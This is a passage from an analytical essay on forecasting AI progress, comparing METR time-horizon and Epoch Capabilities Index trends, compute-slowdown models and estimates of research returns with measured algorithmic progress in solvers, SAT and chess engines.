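Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) turn this worry into a forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They use the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by the time a skilled human would need. The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

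Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, software efficiency, A, improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. If training compute and experimental compute grow together, then

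growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own compute projections, as reported in the press, in which growth continues at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. Under those projections, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend is simply extended. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

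The forecast assumes that compute for experiments is the only limit on software research, so a million extra researchers would add nothing without more compute. The model therefore rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, as Whitfill and colleagues state, and its results aren't evidence against one. They also tried a version in which human researchers contribute. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, only slightly less than before. But this version assumes that staff grows 1.6-fold a year, so it wouldn't describe a laboratory that could suddenly run millions of AI researchers.

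They tested the first part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the software stays the same and only compute varies. The time horizon rose with compute much as the model requires, with some levelling off among the largest models. This supports the link between compute and ability. The test didn't examine the second link, which makes software progress depend on compute by assuming that experiments are the only limit on research.

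### How much of the rate belongs to software?

The experiments allow a rough comparison between progress with growing compute and progress with the size of the training run held fixed.

| Source | What changes | Period | Training compute | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Design and scaling recipe | 2017–2025 | Grows to 2×10^23 FLOP | 3.5× |
| Tillman, from the same results | Design and scaling recipe | 2017–2025 | Fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9× |
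| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | Model recipe and data | 2019–2025 | Fixed at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× |
| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | Model recipe alone | 2019–2025 | Fixed at 10^19 FLOP | 1.24× |

In the first two rows, about half the doublings disappear when training runs stop growing. The third row is closer to what a forecaster needs because it begins after the Transformer and includes data. Its rate of 1.57-fold a year is about two-thirds of a doubling, compared with a little over one and a half doublings for the standard estimate of threefold a year and more than three for Ho's estimate of tenfold. Counted in doublings, controlled experiments at fixed compute have so far reproduced about 40% of the standard estimate and 20% of Ho's.

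Crediting the whole remainder to growing compute would be wrong, because the small experiments omit synthetic data and nearly all of post-training. They also hold compute fixed at a very low level. If a laboratory's hardware stopped growing tomorrow, its training runs would still be enormous, so any new scale-dependent invention would improve them immediately. A reasonable estimate is that pre-training software would have improved 1.5-fold to 2-fold a year without larger training runs, and somewhat faster at the scale of the leading laboratories. How much post-training would add is unknown.

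Even that lower rate of 1.5-fold to 2-fold a year comes from years when research inputs were multiplying. Fixing the size of the final training run in an experiment doesn't remove the effect of growing staff, data budgets and compute for trying out ideas, all of which helped researchers find the improvements. Nobody has measured how fast software would have improved if those inputs had stayed the same.

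## Does the rate change with the years and the measure chosen?

Software progress is hard to separate from growing compute, so many forecasters use trends in overall ability instead. These trends are easier to measure, but the rate they show depends on the starting year, which also determines the reference class. A forecaster who starts in 2019 compares future AI with everything since GPT-2, while one who starts in 2024 compares it mostly with reasoning models.

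### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from tasks that take a person seconds, such as picking out a certain kind of file by its name, to one that takes 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI system tried each task about eight times.

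AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks, and the researchers described the decline with the formula

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)),

where t is the length of the task, β is how steeply success falls with length, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. These figures measure how hard the tasks are. They don't tell us how long a system works, since AI systems usually finish much faster than people do.

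Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates, and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The estimate of any single model's horizon is much less certain, often by a factor of two in either direction. But an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all models together, which changes the slope of the line less than its height.

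### Three windows and three forecasts

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the estimates with 228 tasks. The doubling time over the full series was about 196 days, close to the original 207, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

The table applies each rate to the same starting value of 320 minutes, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. A month of work is 167 hours.

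| Years fitted | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 11.5× | 61 hours | 2.8 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48× | 250 hours | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 295× | 1,570 hours | 1.2 years |

After two years, the forecasts range from a week and a half of work to more than nine months.

The 89-day figure is the least reliable. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it used only seven leading models. The figure also depends on the choice of tasks. With mostly the same models, switching to the new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, and the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR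 had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. One of the original authors wrote for METR (2026) that systematic errors in the lengths assigned to the other tasks could distort the estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025.

Results from 2026 allow a rough check of the three rates, which imply horizons of about 8, 11 and 15 hours by April 2026 when projected from Opus 4.5. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, at 16 hours or more. That result favours the rate from the shortest window, but METR warned at the time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The fits over longer periods have hardly changed. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file, gives doubling times of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023,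 using models up to April 2026.

The long window has so far predicted slower progress than occurred. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, notes that it implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours for the leading model by the end of 2026, and models were close to that by spring. The faster pace in the short window may still prove temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

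### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one rating per model, much as Ho and colleagues did in their 2025 study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Two years after GPT-5, the best score would be 166 at the older rate and 180 at the newer one. This 14-point difference equals the gap between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o1, released that December.

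The size of the speed-up depends on the measure and on where the analyst puts the break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the ECI from April 2024, but only 40% in METR's time horizons, from October 2024. Comparing METR's rate since 2024 with its rate for the full series would suggest that the pace of progress more than doubled.

A rise of 15 ECI points a year and a time horizon that doubles every three months may describe the same progress, though the second sounds much faster. From GPT-4 to o3, the ECI rose by 21 points while METR's updated estimate of the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 121, or about five doublings. That is roughly 4 points per doubling. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every 100 days if the ECI rises by 15 points a year, and every six months if it rises by 8. The ECI behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon,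 so a steady rise in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

The horizon could also double faster and faster while another measure of ability rises steadily. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets 97% of steps right completes a 23-step task about half the time. At 98% that length rises to 34 steps, at 99% it is 69, and at 100% there is no limit. Each one-point rise in accuracy lengthens the horizon by more than the last.

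METR's note on limitations similarly argues that AI able to do anything a person can would arguably have an infinite time horizon. The doubling time would therefore have to shrink at some point before then, though nobody knows when. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures group, the predicted arrival of AI that fully automates coding ranges from 2028 to 2050, depending on the assumptions about this shrinkage.

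How steady progress looks on the ECI depends partly on how its makers built the scale. *General capability* compares the scale to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A different but equally reasonable spacing of the points could turn a straight line into a curve.

### One rate or several?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace more systematically, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this.

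Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted those three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to a precise rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused recent training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. But the three measures that did show acceleration consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, which lets developers train models by reinforcement learning. Progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

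Even within programming, the rate depends on the test. For 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems. They suspect that part of the difference arises because the people who estimated task lengths for SWE-bench underestimated the easiest problems, which makes older models look worse and progress look faster.

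Progress in mathematics and programming therefore had at least two rates between 2018 and 2025, the later about twice the earlier. The seven-month doubling time is an average over both periods. The early rate is poorly measured, since METR's series has only three models from before 2023 and Epoch AI warns against relying on ECI scores that old. Neither rate measures software progress by human researchers alone, because both include the effect of growing compute and the later one may include some help from AI.

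### Has growth begun to level off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data are about as consistent with a plateau as with continued exponential growth. They fitted the curve

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Here γ is the ceiling, and the other two constants set the speed and timing. A curve like this looks exponential at first, rises fastest at half its ceiling, and then flattens out. That halfway point is the inflection point, and their best fit put it on 6 June 2025. The average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

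Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors aren't comparable. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, being ten minutes off for GPT-5 counts as much as giving GPT-2 a horizon of ten minutes instead of two seconds. Ge and colleagues' curve therefore depends mostly on the last few models.

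Later models have passed its ceiling. METR originally estimated 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. If those were near the halfway point, the ceiling is around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in their data, reached 289 minutes on the same set of tasks, though with a very wide interval. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours.

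METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains why the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is shaky. METR had already corrected a mistake that inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. Better performance can also lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would become steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, and also correcting errors in the task lengths lowers it to a little over 5 hours, which is still well above 200 minutes.

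Ge and colleagues also offer a more elaborate model, which multiplies an AI's basic ability by a bonus for reasoning. The two level off at different times, with an inflection point in November 2024 for basic ability and one projected for June 2026 for reasoning. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so horizons published by May can't test it. Later horizons may not help much either, because METR's longest task takes 30 hours. The ECI has shown no sign of a plateau since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI describes the leading score as rising in a straight line from September 2024, at 14 points a year.

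Their account of the long trend is more useful than their dates. They see it as a series of inventions, each of which grows quickly and then levels off, so the trend continues only if new inventions keep arriving. On this view, the rate measured since 2019 averages the arrival of reasoning with the quieter years before it. Using the rate since 2024 instead means assuming that the fast early growth of one invention is normal.

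### Why curves that agree about the past diverge

Let E be the horizon on an exponential trend and L the ceiling of a levelling-off curve that starts out the same. The levelling-off curve then has a horizon of

E / (1 + E/L).

When the exponential trend reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the levelling-off curve is only 9% lower. When the exponential trend reaches the ceiling, the levelling-off curve is at its inflection point and half as high, a gap no bigger than the usual uncertainty in one model's horizon. After three more doublings, which take 13 months at one doubling every 131 days, the exponential trend is nine times as high as the levelling-off curve.

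On its tracker, METR rejects curves that level off, partly because it sees no sign of a slowdown. That is a weak reason, since a slowdown would be hard to see until about halfway to the ceiling. METR's better reason is that when the data cover only the early part of such a curve, small changes in them can produce very different ceilings, which makes a fitted ceiling nearly uninformative.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful statistical model, which allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Four curves fit the updated data almost equally well: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. The first three all eventually reach a one-month horizon, but the levelling-off curve almost never does. Kwa replied that the alternatives might fit worse with the data from 2019 onward,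 but when that data was added, still no curve fit clearly better than the rest. A forecaster's choice of curve therefore depends mostly on beliefs from outside the data.

### Tasks that AI can't yet do

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by Epoch AI, thinks extrapolation works well only for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, because other tasks have no trend to extend. He reproduces a table from 2016 of what AI could and couldn't do. It doesn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions, which became some of AI's main uses within a decade, so anyone extending the trends of 2016 would have missed them.

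METR's series has the same limitation. Its designers mostly choose tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, so the trend reflects progress on tasks just beyond current ability. Time horizons also vary between fields, and are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer than on METR's software tasks.

Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which shows how much compute is enough for any task that people can do. He estimates that a brain uses about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30, and the largest AI training runs have already passed that. Developers still lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution needed at most 10^45 FLOP to find one, and AI developers have probably used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any of the remaining powers of ten. A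 thousandfold increase in that total by 2030 would cover 3 of at least 15 powers of ten, which gives about a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model.

He thinks 10% is too low, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. But the number comes mostly from the assumption of equal likelihood, for which he has no direct evidence. His argument against extrapolation is stronger. Past scores can't include abilities that no system has yet shown, so the argument applies to both optimistic and pessimistic trends.

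## How fast does software outside AI improve?

Records of other software go back decades. For programs that people actually use, they mostly show gains of 10% to 90% a year, compared with the standard estimate of 200% for AI.

Some well-known claims about software rest on a single case. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president said that in many areas better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster chips had. Its evidence was a production-planning problem. Sherry and Thompson recount in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* that the problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster machines sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms by a factor of 43,000, which is equivalent to speed roughly doubling every year for 15 years.

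### Counting steps in textbook algorithms

To find out whether such cases are typical, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to cover the whole of computer science. They chose 11 subfields, from cryptography to robotics, and took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s for each, where one existed. From 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, they identified 113 families of algorithms, each a set that solves the same problem, such as sorting a list. On average, researchers had improved on a family's first algorithm only 1.44 times.

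Sherry and Thompson didn't run any programs. They compared how many steps each algorithm needs in the worst case for a problem of size n, where n might be the length of the list. The yearly rate is

(steps with the old algorithm / steps with the new one)^(1/t) − 1,

where t is the number of years. One of their examples is the search for the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. The first method, from 1977, needed about n³ steps. Researchers soon reduced this to n² and then to n × log n, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane found a method that needs only about n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a million steps instead of a billion billion.

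The count ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that needs 4n steps counts the same as one that needs n. This could overstate the improvement from new algorithms. For instance, the theoretically fastest methods for multiplying large tables of numbers have such huge constants that nobody seems to have used them. Sherry and Thompson therefore counted the steps in full for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found nearly the same improvements.

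Just under half the families had improved little or not at all, even for large problems. For some, the first algorithm may already have been the best possible, while others may have received little attention from researchers. At the other extreme, 14% of families had improved by more than 1,000% a year, or over elevenfold. These families typically began with an algorithm whose number of steps multiplies with each small increase in problem size, making it impractical for all but tiny problems. Researchers later found algorithms whose number of steps grows much more slowly.

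An average improvement of 1,000% a year can include many years without progress. For example, one of the transformed families arranges a sorted list for fast lookup. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut this to n³ steps, and two other researchers cut it to n × log n that same year. Nobody has found a better exact method since.

### What the 28% refers to

The median family improved 6% a year for problems of size 1,000, 15% for size 1 million and 28% for size 1 billion. The earlier draft found the same three medians using a somewhat different list of 128 families. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson correctly cite the 28% figure for large problems in their work on the software intelligence explosion, but it holds only at a size of 1 billion. A forecaster could as easily have picked 6% or 15% from the same study.

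Size matters this much because a better algorithm usually speeds up larger problems by a larger factor. Suppose an algorithm family went from n² steps to n × log n over 40 years. The same invention then gives a yearly improvement of 12% for a thousand items, 31% for a million and 54% for a billion. Scale-dependent improvements in AI work the same way, so AI isn't unusual in having them.

It isn't obvious what n should be for a language model. If it is the amount of training text, which now runs to trillions of words, even the 28% is slightly low. When n is about 1 trillion, the median family improved as fast as computer chips did, at roughly 32% a year between 1978 and 2017 by Sherry and Thompson's measure.

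### Solvers for planning problems

Tests of working programs avoid some of the guesswork. Companies use linear programming to find, say, the cheapest production schedule within a set of limits. Mixed-integer programming adds quantities that must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks, which makes the problems much harder. Several firms sell programs, called solvers, for these problems. Old versions still run, so anyone with the licences can compare versions on the same machine.

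In 2012, Robert Bixby compared old and new solvers on 1,892 real mixed-integer problems. Hernandez and Brown calculate from his results that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. That is 90% a year, or nearly 700,000-fold in total. Chips improved about 1,500-fold over the same period. Bixby ran a company that sells one of the solvers, so he had a reason to show fast progress. But he stopped each attempt after 30,000 seconds, which understated progress by making the oldest solvers look faster than they were. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with faster measured progress over that period.

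A later test found much slower progress. Koch, Berthold and colleagues, in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best result from three solvers of the early 2000s with the best from the leading solvers of about 2020. They ran the old solvers on an old Pentium III and the new ones on a modern processor. To separate the two effects, they also ran one unchanged solver on both machines, which showed that the hardware had become about 20 times faster. The software had become about 9 times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming. Over 20 years that is about 12% and 22% a year. (Their own summary mentions 42% a year, but that includes the faster hardware.)

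So mixed-integer solvers improved by 90% a year by Bixby's measure and 22% by that of Koch and colleagues. The periods differ, since Bixby's ended by 2012, but the averaging probably matters too. Bixby added up the time spent on all the problems, so the slowest problems dominate his total, and slow problems tend to speed up most. Koch and colleagues used a version of the geometric mean, in which halving the time counts about the same for a quick problem as for a slow one. Speedups also varied widely between problems. Some of their examples ran only 33 times faster, almost entirely because of hardware, while one ran more than 40,000 times faster.

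Their average also misses some of the most important progress, which is on problems the old solvers couldn't finish at all. These made up 156 of the 240 test problems that the new solvers could finish. Koch and colleagues warn in the abstract of the published study, *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, that their figures considerably understate the improvement in algorithms for this reason. Studies of AI that hold ability fixed also miss progress on tasks that earlier systems couldn't do.

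### Logic puzzles and chess

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, used results from the field's regular competitions, where many solvers attempt the same problems. She found 189 practical or hand-made problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The best solver took on average 35% less time after two years, which makes it about 24% faster each year. For randomly generated problems, her tables imply between 13% and 40%. (Her summary gives 5–15%, which is lower than the tables suggest.)

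In 2020, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran old SAT solvers on new computers and new solvers on old computers, a comparison they called a time leap. They concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, convert this into a doubling time for software of two years from 1997 to 2018, or 41% a year. The figure is a rough conversion rather than a measurement, because they assume that hardware doubled every two years and that software exactly matched it.

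Erdil and colleagues have much better data for Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers test every change. Chess programs have Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Giving Stockfish more computing time also raises its rating, so Erdil and colleagues could convert rating gains into savings of compute with the formula

efficiency gain = e^(rating gain / 143).

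About 99 points therefore count as a doubling. From 2013 to 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year. Most of the gains were small. The one big jump came from machine learning in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

Grace's estimates for other fields are rougher. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year. Faster hardware seems to account for around half the gain in both games. The largest number factored into primes grew by 5.5 digits a year, but the later records used about 10,000 times as much computing, so Grace couldn't isolate software's contribution. Across the fields she could judge, software contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. If hardware performance doubled every two years and those percentages compare numbers of doublings, software improved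 about 19–41% a year.

### Why AI's rate isn't directly comparable

Sherry and Thompson count the steps an algorithm needs to solve a problem exactly in the worst case. AI researchers count the compute a model needs to reach a given test score, and the model may still get many answers wrong. Hernandez and Brown considered counting steps for neural networks but judged it impractical, because the answers are approximate and nobody has a clear measure of how hard the problem is.

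These two kinds of measurement can disagree. Sherry and Thompson record no improvement when one exponential-time algorithm replaces another, since large problems stay out of reach either way. Every known exact algorithm for SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, so their method would place SAT among the families that never improved, even though SAT solvers have become much faster on the problems people use them to solve. The same is true of mixed-integer programming, the fastest-improving field in Hernandez and Brown's comparison. Sherry and Thompson's median may therefore understate progress in working software. They also leave out approximate algorithms, which may have drawn researchers away from exact ones.

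Solver tests are closer to AI studies, because both use a fixed set of problems and measure the resources needed to get results. But a faster solver saves time on every run, whereas the standard rate for AI measures the compute needed to train a model once. It would be more natural to compare solver speed with the efficiency of running a trained model.

Many classical problems also have a proven lower bound on the computation they require. An algorithm that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs at least about n × log n comparisons in the worst case, and several old methods already achieve this. Kadane's method reads each number in the list about once, and any exact method must read every number. Algorithms for these problems can't improve further on the measure Sherry and Thompson use. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the compute needed to train a capable AI system, and the human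 brain suggests that there is still room to improve.

The choice of unit can even make the same field look fast or slow. Grace measured machine learning by percentage accuracy and reported steeply diminishing progress in many areas. For example, programs that work out the grammar of sentences went from about 90% accuracy in 1992 to 93% in 2008. Her report also quotes Yann LeCun, a leading neural network researcher, describing the shock when AlexNet won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold reduction in compute over the next seven years, which few readers of Grace's accuracy figures would have expected.

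### Which problems end up in the record

People tend to study and publicise problems where progress has been fast. Grace warns that this makes many records optimistic, and she trusts competitions more than histories compiled afterwards. The two can differ greatly, as they do for SAT solvers, which improved by 24% a year in her competition data. But one researcher collected old problems to illustrate how fast the solvers had improved, and the time to solve one of these fell from 40.66 seconds in 1994 to 0.02 seconds in 2001. That is roughly threefold a year, the same as the standard rate for AI, though faster computers may account for some of it.

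Grace takes one of her physics examples from a report that argued for funding large simulations. According to that report, better algorithms sped up certain simulations of magnetic materials ten-million-fold between 1970 and 1995, or about 90% a year. She suspects its authors chose examples to show progress. The production-planning problem from 1988 has the same weakness.

Textbooks distort the record in the opposite direction because they teach problems that researchers solved long ago, and every year without an improvement lowers the average annual gain. For a list of a million numbers, Kadane's method is a trillion times faster than the first algorithm for the same problem. This is a gain of about 250-fold a year over the five years from 1977 to 1982, but it falls to 93% a year if the average includes the years from 1982 to 2019, which brought no further improvement.

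The standard rate for AI is based on language models, which forecasters became interested in because they were improving quickly. It also covers a short period when thousands of people were working on them. A fair comparison would use other fields during their own busy years, but even then a short period can mislead. For example, SAT solvers became about 15% faster a year between the 2007 and 2009 competitions and about 56% faster a year between 2009 and 2011, although a change of computers may explain a little of the difference.

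### Where AI falls

The table leaves out the effect of faster hardware wherever the source allows it.

| Software | Period | Yearly gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median textbook family, size 1,000 | Since 1940 at the earliest | 6% | Sherry and Thompson |
| Linear programming solvers | 2001–2020 | 12% | Koch and colleagues |
| Median textbook family, size 1 million | Since 1940 at the earliest | 15% | Sherry and Thompson |
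| Mixed-integer solvers | 2001–2020 | 22% | Koch and colleagues |
| SAT solvers, repeated competition problems | 2007–2011 | 24% | Grace |
| Median textbook family, size 1 billion | Since 1940 at the earliest | 28% | Sherry and Thompson |
| SAT solvers, time leap | 1997–2018 | About 41% | Erdil and colleagues |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 55% | Erdil and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer solvers, Bixby's test | 21 years to about 2012 | 90% | Hernandez and Brown |
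| Top 14% of textbook families | Since 1940 at the earliest | Over 1,000% | Sherry and Thompson |

Among the textbook families, AI's standard rate of 200% a year is high but not extreme. At a size of 1 billion, 43% of families improved faster than hardware, and 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. A rate of 200% is therefore faster than at least 57% of families and slower than at least 14%. But the fastest 14% improved by replacing impractical methods with usable ones, whereas AI's rate compares systems that already worked. I wouldn't put much weight on AI's rank among these families, and the working programs are a better guide.

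Whether AI has improved unusually fast compared with those programs depends on which estimate of its rate is right. Bixby's solvers improved by 0.9 doublings a year and Stockfish by 0.6. If AI improves threefold a year, that is 1.6 doublings, which would be faster than any sustained rate in the table for a working program, but less than twice the fastest. At Ho's tenfold a year, AI would improve by 3.3 doublings and be a clear outlier.

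The solver tests held the problems and hardware fixed, so the closest comparison is AI's progress at a fixed training-run size. For pre-training, that was probably 1.5-fold to 2-fold a year, or 0.6 to 1 doublings. That rate is ordinary for the fast group. The low end of AI's range is level with Stockfish, and the high end is slightly ahead of Bixby's solvers. Including post-training would raise the figure by an unknown amount. AI's inputs also grew unusually fast. For comparison, the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day grew only about 23% a year.

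Software in this group can sustain its rate of improvement. Mixed-integer solvers did so for 21 years by Bixby's measure, nearly twice as long as the period from 2012 to 2023 used to estimate AI's standard rate.

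## Do improvements get harder to find faster in some fields than in others?

A field can improve slowly because its problems are hard or because hardly anyone works on them. The difference matters a lot for takeoff because automated research would add many workers to a field without making its problems any easier. Mixed-integer solvers improved faster than linear programming solvers, but a forecaster can't tell from that which of them would gain more from the added workers.

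The growth of research effort matters as well as its size. Suppose two fields both improve 30% a year, but one's research staff grows 5% a year and the other's doubles every year. Improvements are getting harder to find much faster in the field that has to keep doubling its staff, although a table of improvement rates would show no difference between the two.

### The law of motion

Economists have a standard formula for this, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe the growth of whole economies. Erdil and colleagues apply it to software:

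(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ.

A is the efficiency of the software, and the left side is its growth rate. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ describes how strongly extra research speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve the software half as fast once its efficiency has doubled. If β is 0, improvements never get harder to find. The constant θ sets the overall speed. Whitfill and colleagues used the same law to forecast the effects of a compute slowdown, with experimental compute as the research input.

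Now suppose that efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A while I^λ grows at the rate λ × g_I. They cancel out only if

β × g_A = λ × g_I, which means that r = λ/β = g_A/g_I.

If efficiency grows 20% a year and research input grows 10%, r is 2. When both growth rates are constant, cumulative research grows as fast as current research, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, which is four times as much if r is a half, twice as much if r is 1, and 1.4 times as much if r is 2.

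The constant θ does not affect r, so a field's speed of improvement alone is a poor guide to its r. Two fields with the same r can improve at very different speeds, and a slow field can have a higher r than a fast one.

For fast-growing quantities, the growth rates in this ratio need to be natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Software that triples every year has a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

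### Returns in five kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. They had the best data on the chess engine Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. For the other four, they had only an average rate of progress and measured research input by the number of people who published papers on the subject. Their figures for reinforcement learning are for the amount of practice, rather than compute, that a program needs to reach a given score in Atari games.

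In the table, the growth in authors is each field's rate of progress divided by the simple ratio g_A/g_I that the study reports. The values of r for those four fields are medians.

| Field | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in research input | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 55% | 23% (tests) | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 152% | About 89% (authors) | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
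| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 113% | About 58% (authors) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 41% | About 9% (authors) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 12% | About 8% (authors) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, but they seem to have had more than twice the returns, because the number of authors hardly grew. Linear programming improved the slowest, but its central estimate of returns isn't far below computer vision's.

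These differences may not be real. The four intervals based on author counts all include the range from 1.28 to 2.42, so improvements could have been getting harder to find at the same rate in all four fields. Chess appears to have a lower r, but its research input is the number of tests, so its r measures the returns to running more experiments rather than hiring more researchers.

Chess also shows how inaccurate the simple ratio can be. Dividing Stockfish's 55% yearly improvement by the 23% yearly growth in tests gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the value from the full statistical model. The ratio works when growth has settled to a steady rate, and Stockfish's doesn't seem to have done so. With an r of 0.83 and tests growing 23% a year, the steady rate of improvement would be about 19% a year, so the law implies that Stockfish's progress should eventually slow considerably. If language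 models are also in a fast early phase, dividing their growth rates will overstate r for the same reason.

### Does the measured effort explain the progress?

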